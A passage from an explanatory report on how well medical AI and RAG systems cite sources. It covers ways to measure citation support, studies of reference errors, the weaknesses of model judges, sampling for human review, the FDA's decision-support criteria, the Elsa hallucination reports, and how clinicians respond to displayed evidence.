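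They write that the design ensures a source for every assertion, but acknowledge that RAG systems can cite the wrong source. The guarantee therefore depends on the critic, which can also make mistakes.

In the paper's own worked example, the system recommends 30 mL of fluid per kilogram for suspected sepsis and describes this as a strong recommendation, citing the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline. The recommendation is weak in that guideline, though it was strong in the previous edition, from 2016.

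*Don't Make AI Smarter. Make It Traceable* (Pandey, 2026), an opinion article for the pharmaceutical industry, uses this framework to argue that hospitals have already worked out how to make AI traceable. That gives the framework too much credit, since it is only a proposal. Pandey's practical suggestion is still useful. Experts write and approve one report on a manufacturing process, and the model may cite only that report when drafting a regulatory submission. An inspector can then trace each sentence to an approved page, but can trace it further only if the report cites the production records behind it.

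### What exact quotations leave unsolved

An exact quotation can still be out of context, such as a trial result presented as dosing advice, or out of date, such as text from version 3 of a document that has since been revised. Filtering by version guards against outdated quotations. Storing context with each passage guards against quotations being misread, since software can display that context beside the quotation.

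Quotations also don't resolve conflicts between sources. For medicine X, quoting both the label and the guideline is enough. But with twenty trials that studied different doses and patients, a list of quotations would leave the reader to do most of the work of reconciling them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer one alternative for such cases in *DoAtlas-1*. They turned the findings of 754 studies into 1,445 structured records, each with the population, treatments compared, outcome, time period and size of the effect. Software calculates an answer from matching records, lists them and flags conflicts. If it can't calculate an answer, it reports why. It could process 80.5% of queries, but this figure doesn't measure how many answers were right. The method also moves the risk to the earlier step of creating records, where a mistake affects every answer that uses the record.

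The model still selects which passages to quote, so an answer made up entirely of exact quotations can omit an important warning. For the most serious risks, a team can have software add the necessary passages automatically. For example, whenever the system quotes a dose, the software could add the label's list of patients who must not take the medicine. To detect other omissions, the team needs test questions for which experts have marked all the necessary passages.

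### Which design suits which task

| Task | Suitable design | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a dose, limit or legal requirement | Source text only | A missing condition or exception |
| Explaining a rule to a professional | Quotation by reference, with labelled explanation | A wrong explanation beside a correct quotation |
| Writing routine text from structured data | Field references | The wrong field or a hidden calculation |
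| Answering a broad question from several documents | Evidence chosen before writing | Changed meaning |
| Exploring unfamiliar literature | Free writing with a citation for every claim | Citations that don't support the claims |

Character ranges are useful in any of these designs when the reader needs to find the exact words in a long document.

A system can also combine designs within one answer. A hospital might let the model explain freely why kidney function affects the dose of medicine X, but have software reject any dose that didn't come from a lookup. The model could then display 25 mg as the recommended dose only if an approved source contained that figure, although it could still choose a dose meant for another patient.

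## Checking whether citations support the claims

A system can take every dose from an approved source and still cite passages that don't support its explanations. To find out how often this happens, a team has to check each claim in the answers against the passage cited for it.

### From an answer to a score

The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with the passages it cites.
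3. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
4. Combine the judgements into rates.

The choices made at each step can change the result. The original answer about medicine X was "The maximum dose is 50 mg daily, and 25 mg is recommended in frail patients [label]". Someone who treats this sentence as one claim finds it unsupported, while someone who splits it finds one supported claim and one unsupported claim. How claims are paired with passages also matters, because some claims need two passages. "The trial used higher doses than the label allows" depends on both the trial report and the label, so a judge who sees one passage at a time would reject it.

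Three measures are common, though their names vary between papers.

| Measure | What it counts | Medicine X answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support rate | Claims that at least one cited passage supports, out of all claims | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Share of fully supported answers | Answers in which the citations support every claim | 0 of 1 |
| Citation precision | Pairs of a claim and a citation in which the passage supports the claim, out of all such pairs | 1 of 2, or 50% |

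If the system had also cited the guideline for the 50 mg claim, the claim support rate would have stayed at 50%, but citation precision would have fallen to one in three because the guideline gives no maximum. A claim without a citation lowers the claim support rate but doesn't affect precision, so a system can achieve high precision by citing little. None of these measures covers citation faithfulness, since a passage can support a claim that the model wrote from memory.

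A high claim support rate can go with a low share of fully supported answers. Suppose an answer contains eight claims, and the citations support each one with an independent probability of 0.9. The probability that they support all eight is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

so only 43% of such answers are fully supported. With four claims per answer, the figure is 66%. A clinician who acts on a whole answer needs to know this rate, while a developer comparing two prompts may learn more from the claim support rate.

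### SourceCheckup

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this check with a system named SourceCheckup. They tested seven models with 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements and nearly half of its answers lacked full support.

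An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the pipeline in detail and covers five models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a page on Mayo Clinic's website, the clinical reference UpToDate or the Reddit forum AskDocs. The tested model answered the question and listed web addresses as sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into statements, software downloaded the pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page. A statement counted as supported if any listed page supported it, even if the model had cited that page for something else.

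Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgements of whether the cited source supported the claim in 284 claim-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view in 88.0% of cases, while any two doctors agreed with each other in 85.2% on average. The doctors also reviewed 110 pairs from answers by GPT-4 with web search that the GPT-4 judge had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

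| Model | Working links | Supported statements | Fully supported answers | Working links that supported a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 35.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 32.2% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern for GPT-4 with web search is still useful. Nearly all its links worked and nearly all were relevant to something in the answer, yet almost a third of its statements had no support.

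The same row shows that unsupported statements tend to occur in the same answers. GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer, and 69.4% of statements were supported. If each statement's support were independent of the others, only 11% of answers would be fully supported, but the measured share was 54.3%. One reason is that the model gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, so many unsupported statements fell in those answers. A team has to measure both the share of statements that are supported and the share of answers that are fully supported, because it can't reliably calculate one from the other.

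The results also depended on where the questions came from. With web search, GPT-4 fully supported close to 80% of its answers when the questions were based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% when they were based on Reddit posts. This is another reason to test a system with real users' questions.

### Partial and full support

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested much newer models on a stricter task. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models received the relevant guideline sections and had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. Software checked that each quotation appeared in those sections. A model then judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim or only part of it.

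The table gives results for five of the models, as shares of each model's claims. The last column also includes claims for which a further search of the same sections found a fully supporting quotation.

| Model | Has an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
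| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The same Claude Opus 5 answers would score 97.7% under lenient scoring and 37.1% under strict scoring. Most of the gap comes from quotations that are too short, such as "Maximum 50 mg daily" without the eGFR range. Readers would have to open the label to find the missing condition.

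A poor citation is an inconvenience if the supporting evidence is elsewhere in what the model read. The last column shows that, for Claude Opus 5, searching all of that material raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. The remaining 14.9% are more worrying because the search found no quotation that fully supported them, though some may still be sound conclusions from several passages.

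A model wrote the questions from the guidelines, and every model received the same retrieved sections, so the test was easier than ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues also scored whole sentences, so a model that puts more details in each sentence has more to support. They found, however, that length doesn't fully explain the differences.

For doses and legal requirements, a team should count partial support as no support, because the unsupported part may be a condition that determines whether the dose or requirement applies. The team can report partial support separately for background explanations.

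### Tests of search products

People also get medical answers with citations from products that search the open web. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 health questions from the HealthBench collection, most of them long and conversational.

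After correcting for the judge's errors, the team estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained this instruction. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. On questions the team classed as high-risk, 17.6% of overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

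These rates cover only the 12,175 statements the team could score, out of 24,060 in the overviews. The team set a statement aside when the readable pages didn't support it but another cited page had failed to load. Counting these statements as supported or unsupported would have made the result look better or worse, respectively.

The study also scored the answers against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements, so a team needs to measure both.

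There is less evidence on products made for clinicians. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* compares six tools on writing about eye medicine. Only the clinical search tool OpenEvidence gave citations that were all accurate and complete, while the other five produced many fictitious or incomplete ones. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compares OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 by asking experts which answer they prefer for accuracy, source quality, verifiability and other qualities. These preferences can rank the tools but don't show what share of claims the citations support, which a hospital choosing a product would still need to measure.

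### References that lead to the wrong article

A checker has to know which document a reference identifies before judging whether it supports a claim. Newer models often get references wrong even when they can search the web. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. The share of references with a problem was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

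Misattributions, in which a valid PubMed identifier belonged to a different article, made up 77% of the errors. Only 0.6% of the errors were fabricated references. Since at most 29.6% of any model's references had a problem, fabrications made up less than 0.2% of all references.

Yesil Science concludes that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones, because the difference between topics was not statistically significant. But the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the study gives little reason to rule out a difference.

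In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate of fabrication. They turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 and asked for references. Of the 2,736 references, 7.13% were fabricated, 37.28% had the wrong PubMed identifier, and only 49.34% had all seven details right, from the title to the page numbers. Every reference was fully correct in just 28 of the 350 answers.

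Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if the study didn't exist, if PubMed didn't list it, or if its identifier belonged to no published study. Some of their fabricated references may therefore be real articles.
- Shin and colleagues turned web search on. ChatGPT-5 could search, but Bernstein and colleagues neither controlled nor recorded whether it did.
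- The models were different, and so were the tasks. The length of the list may matter, since *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports that ChatGPT-5 hallucinated citations when users requested long lists of references.
- One student graded each ChatGPT-5 answer, with no second check.

Neither study can be compared directly with human writing, because reference errors vary in seriousness. A misspelled author's name is far less serious than an identifier that leads to another article, so CIDRAP's figure of errors in about one in four journal references isn't equivalent to the rates for Claude and Gemini, even though it looks similar.

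Neither study reports how often citations support the claims. Bernstein and colleagues call their 49.34% an upper bound on reliability, because a perfectly formatted reference can still be irrelevant. That bound is too strict in one respect, since a reference with a wrong page number may still lead the reader to a study that supports the claim.

### What an automated verifier catches

Checking thousands of references by hand is slow, so Shin and colleagues also tested an automated verifier. It uses Chain-of-Verification, in which a language model generates questions for checking a text and answers them separately. According to Yesil Science, experts had classified 270 references, and the verifier caught 60 of the 62 with a problem. It correctly accepted 98.6% of the sound references, a measure known as specificity.

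Suppose a team runs it on 1,000 references from a model with GPT-5.5's problem rate of 11.5%. There would be 115 problem references and 885 sound ones:

$$\text{missed} = 115 \times \tfrac{2}{62} \approx 4 \qquad \text{false alarms} = 885 \times 0.014 \approx 12$$

The verifier would flag about 124 references, and roughly one flag in ten would be false. The balance changes with the problem rate.

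| Problem rate | Problems in 1,000 references | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6% | 296 | 10 | 10 | 3% |
| 11.5% | 115 | 4 | 12 | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 14 | 59% |

As a system improves, a larger share of the alarms are false, even though the verifier is just as good, so a person should check flagged references before anyone deletes them. The number of misses is also uncertain, because the test contained only 62 problems. The result is consistent with a true miss rate of 11%, at which the verifier would miss about 13 of the 115.

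The verifier mainly checks whether a reference's details all belong to the same real article. Yesil Science describes the wider danger as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but the misattributions in its figures are identifiers that lead to the wrong article. The reported results don't show whether the verifier would detect a correct reference to an article that doesn't support the claim. For medicine X, the reference to version 4 of the label is correct, so checking only the reference details would pass the 25 mg claim.

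*Med-V1* (2026) keeps these two checks separate. Software first tries to match each citation to a PubMed record, and a small language model then judges whether the article supports the claim. Citations that match no record count as fabricated. That rule works for questions about research articles but would fail for drug labels and regulations, which are not in PubMed. Matching is easier in a RAG system with its own collection, because software can look up the cited identifier, version and character range in the passage record. The team can then spend its effort on judging support.

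### When the citation looks sound and the content is wrong

In *Detecting Citation Veneer*, Harada (2026) uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that appear well sourced but contain wrong, incomplete or unsupported content. To make such answers easier to find, Harada proposes an audit grid that gives each answer a six-letter tag. A capital letter means a property is present.

| Letter | Property |
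|---|---|
| C | The answer is correct and complete enough not to mislead |
| E | The cited source supports the answer as stated |
| N | All necessary numbers are present and match the evidence |
| H | The answer contains hedging, such as "may" or "possibly" |
| O | The style is promotional or decorative |
| V | The source supports the answer, but the answer is wrong |

Software can set the V tag automatically whenever E is present and C is absent.

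| Answer | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The maximum is 50 mg daily for an eGFR of 30 to 44 [label, version 4]" | CENhov | Correct and supported |
| "No dose adjustment at an eGFR of 38 [label, version 3]" | cEnhoV | Supported by an outdated label, and the current maximum is missing |
| "The maximum dose is 50 mg daily, and 25 mg is recommended in frail patients [label]" | cenhov | The label doesn't contain the 25 mg dose |

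The answer from version 3 gets a V, but only if the person assigning C knows the current rule. The 25 mg answer fits Harada's broad definition of citation veneer but doesn't get a V, because its source doesn't support it. A reviewer who searched only for V would miss this answer.

Harada tested the grid on scripted answers to 120 questions about an invented guideline. In a set written to imitate hasty answering, sources supported 93.3% of the answers, but only 73.3% were correct, and 25.8% received a V. In a set written to imitate careful checking, 3.3% received a V. No language model produced these answers, and Harada alone assigned the tags. The results show that the grid can reveal this kind of error, but not how often real systems make it. A check on 12 public examples was too small to add much.

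Sorting the tags by source document showed that six of the nine hasty answers based on one document, about reviewing medicines after a hospital stay, received a V. This sorting could be useful in a real system, where such a cluster might point to a badly extracted table or an outdated file. An average over all documents would hide the cluster.

The tag doesn't record severity, as Harada acknowledges. A slightly wrong screening interval and a fatal dose both get a lower-case c.

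### Weaknesses of model judges

Most large studies of citation support use a language model to judge it, and the model's errors can change the result considerably. Agnoli and colleagues measured these errors for HallOumi, an open model built to check claims against sources. People checked 100 statements, and HallOumi's verdicts matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the people found support and HallOumi did not, so it was biased towards rejecting sound citations.

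HallOumi recognised 76.1% of the supported statements (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). If a judge accepts a share $q$ of all statements, an estimate of the true share is

$$\text{true share} \approx \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the cited statements in the overviews, which gives a corrected estimate of (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 100 checked statements. If HallOumi's true sensitivity were 85%, the estimate would fall to 50%, and at 66% it would rise to 67%. A team that uses the formula should measure both error rates on its own documents, because a judge that works well on web pages may do worse on tables of doses.

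High overall agreement can also hide failures on the claims that matter most. Abbas and colleagues tested a support checker with altered sources and found that it was poor at detecting changed numbers. A model used as a judge may also accept a true claim that is missing from the passage because it learned the claim in training. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only the question, the claim and the quotations, which prevents confusion from other documents but not reliance on training. Simple software should therefore check numbers, units and exact quotations before a model judges the rest.

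A judge might also favour answers from its own model family. To test for this, Wu and colleagues had doctors check GPT-4's judgements of 100 pairs from Claude 2.1. The doctors agreed with 89% of them, about the same as for GPT-4's own answers.

The choice of judge can greatly change a system's ranking. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compares six AI systems that write medical research papers. When a single model judged them, it ranked one system last, with a score of 55.5, but a three-tier evaluation ranked the same system first, with 81.8. This difference makes a ranking from one unvalidated judge hard to trust, though it doesn't prove that the second ranking is right.

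Many studies don't report enough to assess such problems. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of RAG systems in health care:

| Practice | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Testing whether answers follow from the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
| Checking evidence in fine detail | 22 of 157 (14%) |
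| Testing retrieval separately | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| Agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 with human evaluation (27.7%) |
| Measures against bias in a model judge | 15 of the 41 that used one (36.6%) |
| Evaluation in or close to real use | 17 of 157 (10.8%) |

Zhao and colleagues also found that definitions varied between studies, so "90% faithful" may not mean the same thing in two papers. Running two systems on the same questions with the same judge would be more informative than comparing their published scores.

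### Choosing answers for human review

Human reviewers need two separate samples. They use a random sample to estimate how often the system fails, and a targeted sample to find dangerous failures in questions about doses, contraindications and legal limits, and in questions whose answers draw on several documents. Mixing the two samples would inflate the estimated failure rate if the risky questions are also the hardest.

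For the random sample, a rough guide to the number of claims is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected support rate and $d$ is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. If the team expects about 90% and accepts a margin of 5 percentage points, it needs about 140 claims. These should come from 140 different answers, since unsupported claims cluster. To estimate the share of fully supported answers, reviewers must check every claim in each sampled answer.

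Reviewers should also check claims that the automated judge accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 900 of 1,000 claims and rejects 100. Reviewers check 100 of the accepted claims and find four unsupported, then check 50 of the rejected claims and find ten supported. The estimated number of supported claims is

$$900 \times 0.96 + 100 \times 0.20 = 884$$

or 88.4%. A review of rejected claims alone would never have revealed the estimated 36 unsupported claims that the judge let through.

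The team should ask some questions more than once, because the same prompt can produce different references. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, several people entered the same prompts. On a scale where 100 means everyone got the same articles, OpenEvidence scored 87 and ChatGPT scored 21. If a tool varies as much as ChatGPT did in that test, one answer whose citations support its claims is weak evidence that the next answer's will too.

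Two people with the relevant expertise should judge each claim independently, without seeing the automated verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. Harada recommends a similar check before anyone relies on the audit grid. The team should report how often the first two agreed, because even the doctors in the SourceCheckup study disagreed on about one pair in seven.

Finding no errors in a small sample can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers check 100 dose claims and find every one supported, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a system that states 1,000 doses a month would state about 30 without support. For doses, it is therefore safer for software to check every figure against the label and for people to review any that the software can't match.

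## Showing the evidence to professionals

A team can check a sample of answers before a system goes into use, but a pharmacist or clinician has to judge each answer as it appears on screen. In the United States, the software's status as a medical device depends partly on what they can check there.

### The US legal test

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which spares its developers the FDA's device requirements. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it published on January 6 and reissued on January 29 with a minor correction. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

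1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and drug labels.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals without replacing their judgement.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include software that recommends how to use a drug in line with the drug's current label. Recommending the 50 mg maximum for medicine X fits that description, but recommending the 25 mg dose or giving any advice from version 3 doesn't.

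For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how it reaches its recommendations. The description should include the data and the results of validation studies. Users should be able to identify the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. The output should also include what is known and unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. To avoid information overload, the FDA suggests putting the details that matter most to the decision first and making the rest available on request.

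On the medicine X screen, the known facts would include the label's version and date, the patient's eGFR of 38, and the 30 to 44 range it falls within. The unknowns would include whether this patient counts as frail.

These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the January 6 text with the 2022 edition and conclude that the FDA now expects less detailed disclosure. They consider the earlier requirements almost impossible to meet, but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

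Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if it displays its sources well, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the software didn't prompt them (an error of omission). An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, which developers can still sell under FDA regulation.

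Routine work can be rushed too. In its examples of software that meets the criterion, the FDA assumes that users have enough time and training to assess the sources. Zhang and colleagues warn that health professionals may not have time to check answers against sources. A product could therefore meet the criterion even if its users rarely do so.

### Whether a list of links is enough

A developer could argue that a list of links meets the fourth criterion because the law requires software to enable a review, and a clinician who can open the current label can do one. The FDA recommends that software for drug interaction alerts link directly to an up-to-date source such as DailyMed. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies. It fails the criterion partly because users can't get the full study reports, which links could provide.

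The same example is also a reason not to give a bare list. The software also fails because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or give the warnings from the drug labels. By contrast, the software in an example about kidney failure passes with an output that explains how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information is missing. A link to the whole label of medicine X would leave the clinician to work this out.

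Language models add another difficulty because the model may not have relied on the linked document. As the 25 mg claim shows, a link also doesn't guarantee that the label supports the dose, which the developer could argue is all the clinician needs to know.

The FDA's examples don't include a model that writes its own citations, so it's unclear how the FDA would judge one. Links are easiest to defend in a tool that only finds the relevant section of a label. For a recommendation about a particular patient, a list of links alone probably isn't enough.

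The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI more broadly, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that doesn't change policy. According to a consultant's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper includes automation bias among the things developers might have to test. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety of these devices because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate them.

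### What happened with Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an internal generative AI assistant that helps staff read, summarise and write regulatory documents. At a conference that month, the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that Elsa forces citations when staff work on documents and "can't hallucinate". He later told a trade publication that this applied only when staff used document libraries and Elsa had to cite them. Without a library, it could hallucinate like any other model, as RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports.

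In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* gives more examples, including a reviewer who had stopped using Elsa to draft letters that cited FDA guidance because it made up guidance documents. The made-up documents were believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for them.

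These statements don't all concern the same function:

| Statement | Function it concerned |
|---|---|
| Walsh: Elsa can't hallucinate | Document libraries with forced citations |
| Walsh: Elsa could hallucinate | The ordinary model without a library |
| Three employees: it invents or misrepresents studies | Not specified |
| Reviewer: it invents guidance documents | Drafting letters to companies, with no mention of a library |
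| Another employee: it gave a broken link to a law | Looking up a reference, with no mention of a library |

The employees' reports therefore don't clearly contradict Walsh's narrower claim. The reviewer also said that Elsa had no access to agency files, so staff may often have used it without the relevant documents. But even the narrower claim goes too far, because forcing a model to cite sources can't stop it from misrepresenting a real study.

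The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, responded that he hadn't heard these specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. The department acknowledged to NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and pointed to its guardrails, disclaimers and training. These accounts establish that staff reported serious errors, but none includes an error rate.

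Later versions changed what Elsa can access. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that the FDA replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, and released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026. The agency has also merged more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform and begun connecting it to Elsa, so that staff don't have to upload documents in every chat. The FDA's list of new features includes web search, better searching of large document collections and text recognition for scanned files. It doesn't mention citations, though Elsa may have kept its earlier citation function.

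These changes address the complaint about missing files, but they don't guarantee that Elsa represents the files correctly. The FDA says staff verify all inputs, analysis and outputs. Athni warns that retrieval errors could now spread through the review process, and that checking for them could use up the time Elsa saves. Staff cuts could also leave too few people to check, and reviewers who rely on AI for analysis may gradually lose the skill to spot errors.

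Checking an answer is slow when it is hard to trace back to its source. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* repeats CNN's observation that an employee who gets a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper has no simple way to know whether the summary is accurate. Displaying the evidence better can make that check faster.

### Four ways to display the medicine X answer

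Suppose the system gives the faulty answer "The maximum dose is 50 mg daily, and 25 mg is recommended in frail patients". The table compares four ways to show the answer's sources. The times are rough guesses at how long it takes to check both claims, included only to show the scale of the difference.

| Display | What a busy reader can check | What the reader can easily miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
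| References at the end | Whether the documents are real and suitable | Which document supports which claim | 3 minutes |
| A link after each sentence | Whether the label contains 50 mg | That the same link doesn't support 25 mg | 1 to 2 minutes |
| The passage beside each claim, with the relevant words highlighted | Whether the dose and kidney function match | An exception elsewhere in the label | 15 seconds |
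| Different styling for quotation and inference | Which words come from the label | A claim with the wrong style | A few seconds, plus time to check the source |

A pharmacist who reviews 40 such answers a day would need two hours to check them at three minutes each, but only ten minutes at 15 seconds each. Few pharmacists have two spare hours a day, so most answers would probably go unchecked if the references were at the end.

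Linking each claim separately would help more than linking each sentence, because a sentence can contain two claims. If one of them is a figure of 50 mg, a reader who opens the label, finds that figure and stops has checked only half the sentence. Separate links would be especially helpful if each opened the right section of the right version of the label.

Showing the passage beside the claim lets the reader compare the two without leaving the answer. "Maximum 50 mg daily for an eGFR of 30 to 44" would appear next to the first claim. "No supporting passage found" should appear next to the second, because readers may not notice an empty space. The highlight must include the eGFR range as well as the dose, or it will draw attention away from the range.

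Separate styling lets readers see where the model's interpretation begins, provided that software rather than the model assigns the styles. Each style also needs a written label, because colours may disappear when someone prints the answer or copies it into a patient's record.

None of these displays shows by itself that a passage is out of date, so every passage needs its version and status beside it, such as "version 4, current, checked 1 December 2026".

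The last two designs work well together. For medicine X, the screen could first show the maximum dose and its eGFR range, with the label's exact words underneath, then the inference about this patient and the guideline's advice. The full label section would be one click away, following the FDA's advice on information overload.

### What people do with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, they recruited 303 members of the public online and asked each to type in ten questions. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages that a search had found for that answer or random pages from other people's questions.

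Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than those with one. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and only when participants didn't check them. Answers with random citations that participants had checked scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

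Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%, and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. "Checking" only meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed a web address, so the share who read a source was probably even lower. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because they may have checked when they already had doubts.

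A pharmacist responsible for a dose has more reason to check sources than a participant in an online study, but also less time. The 9.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a hospital, though it suggests that a team shouldn't assume readers will check sources just because they can.

Highlighting can make checking faster. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some answers came with highlights the model had added to mark the facts it used. With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer on average, nearly 25% less than without them. However, the highlights made students more likely to accept wrong answers.

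*Traceable Text* (2024) reports that readers answered questions about texts faster and more accurately when phrases in an AI summary were linked to passages in the original. Accuracy improved most when the summary contained hallucinations. The study used only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question.

The results may differ because the two displays encouraged people to do different things. The links led readers to the original text, and the questions required them to inspect it. The highlights in *HoT* marked what the model labeled as important, which can make faulty reasoning look well grounded. The tasks also differed, so this explanation would need a direct test.

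### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

The experiments on citations and highlights whose participants are known tested members of the public and students. The studies of clinicians below are about AI advice in general and did not compare ways of displaying sources, but they show how hard it can be for experts to reject a wrong suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

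| Experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and a real system might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice. Interpreting an image also differs from checking a dose against a label, because the dose check usually has a clear answer.

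Similar effects occur with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized study in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with radiology residents in which more advanced training appeared to give strong protection, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

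*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output, but comparing notes on average can't show what a physician does when a particular answer is wrong.

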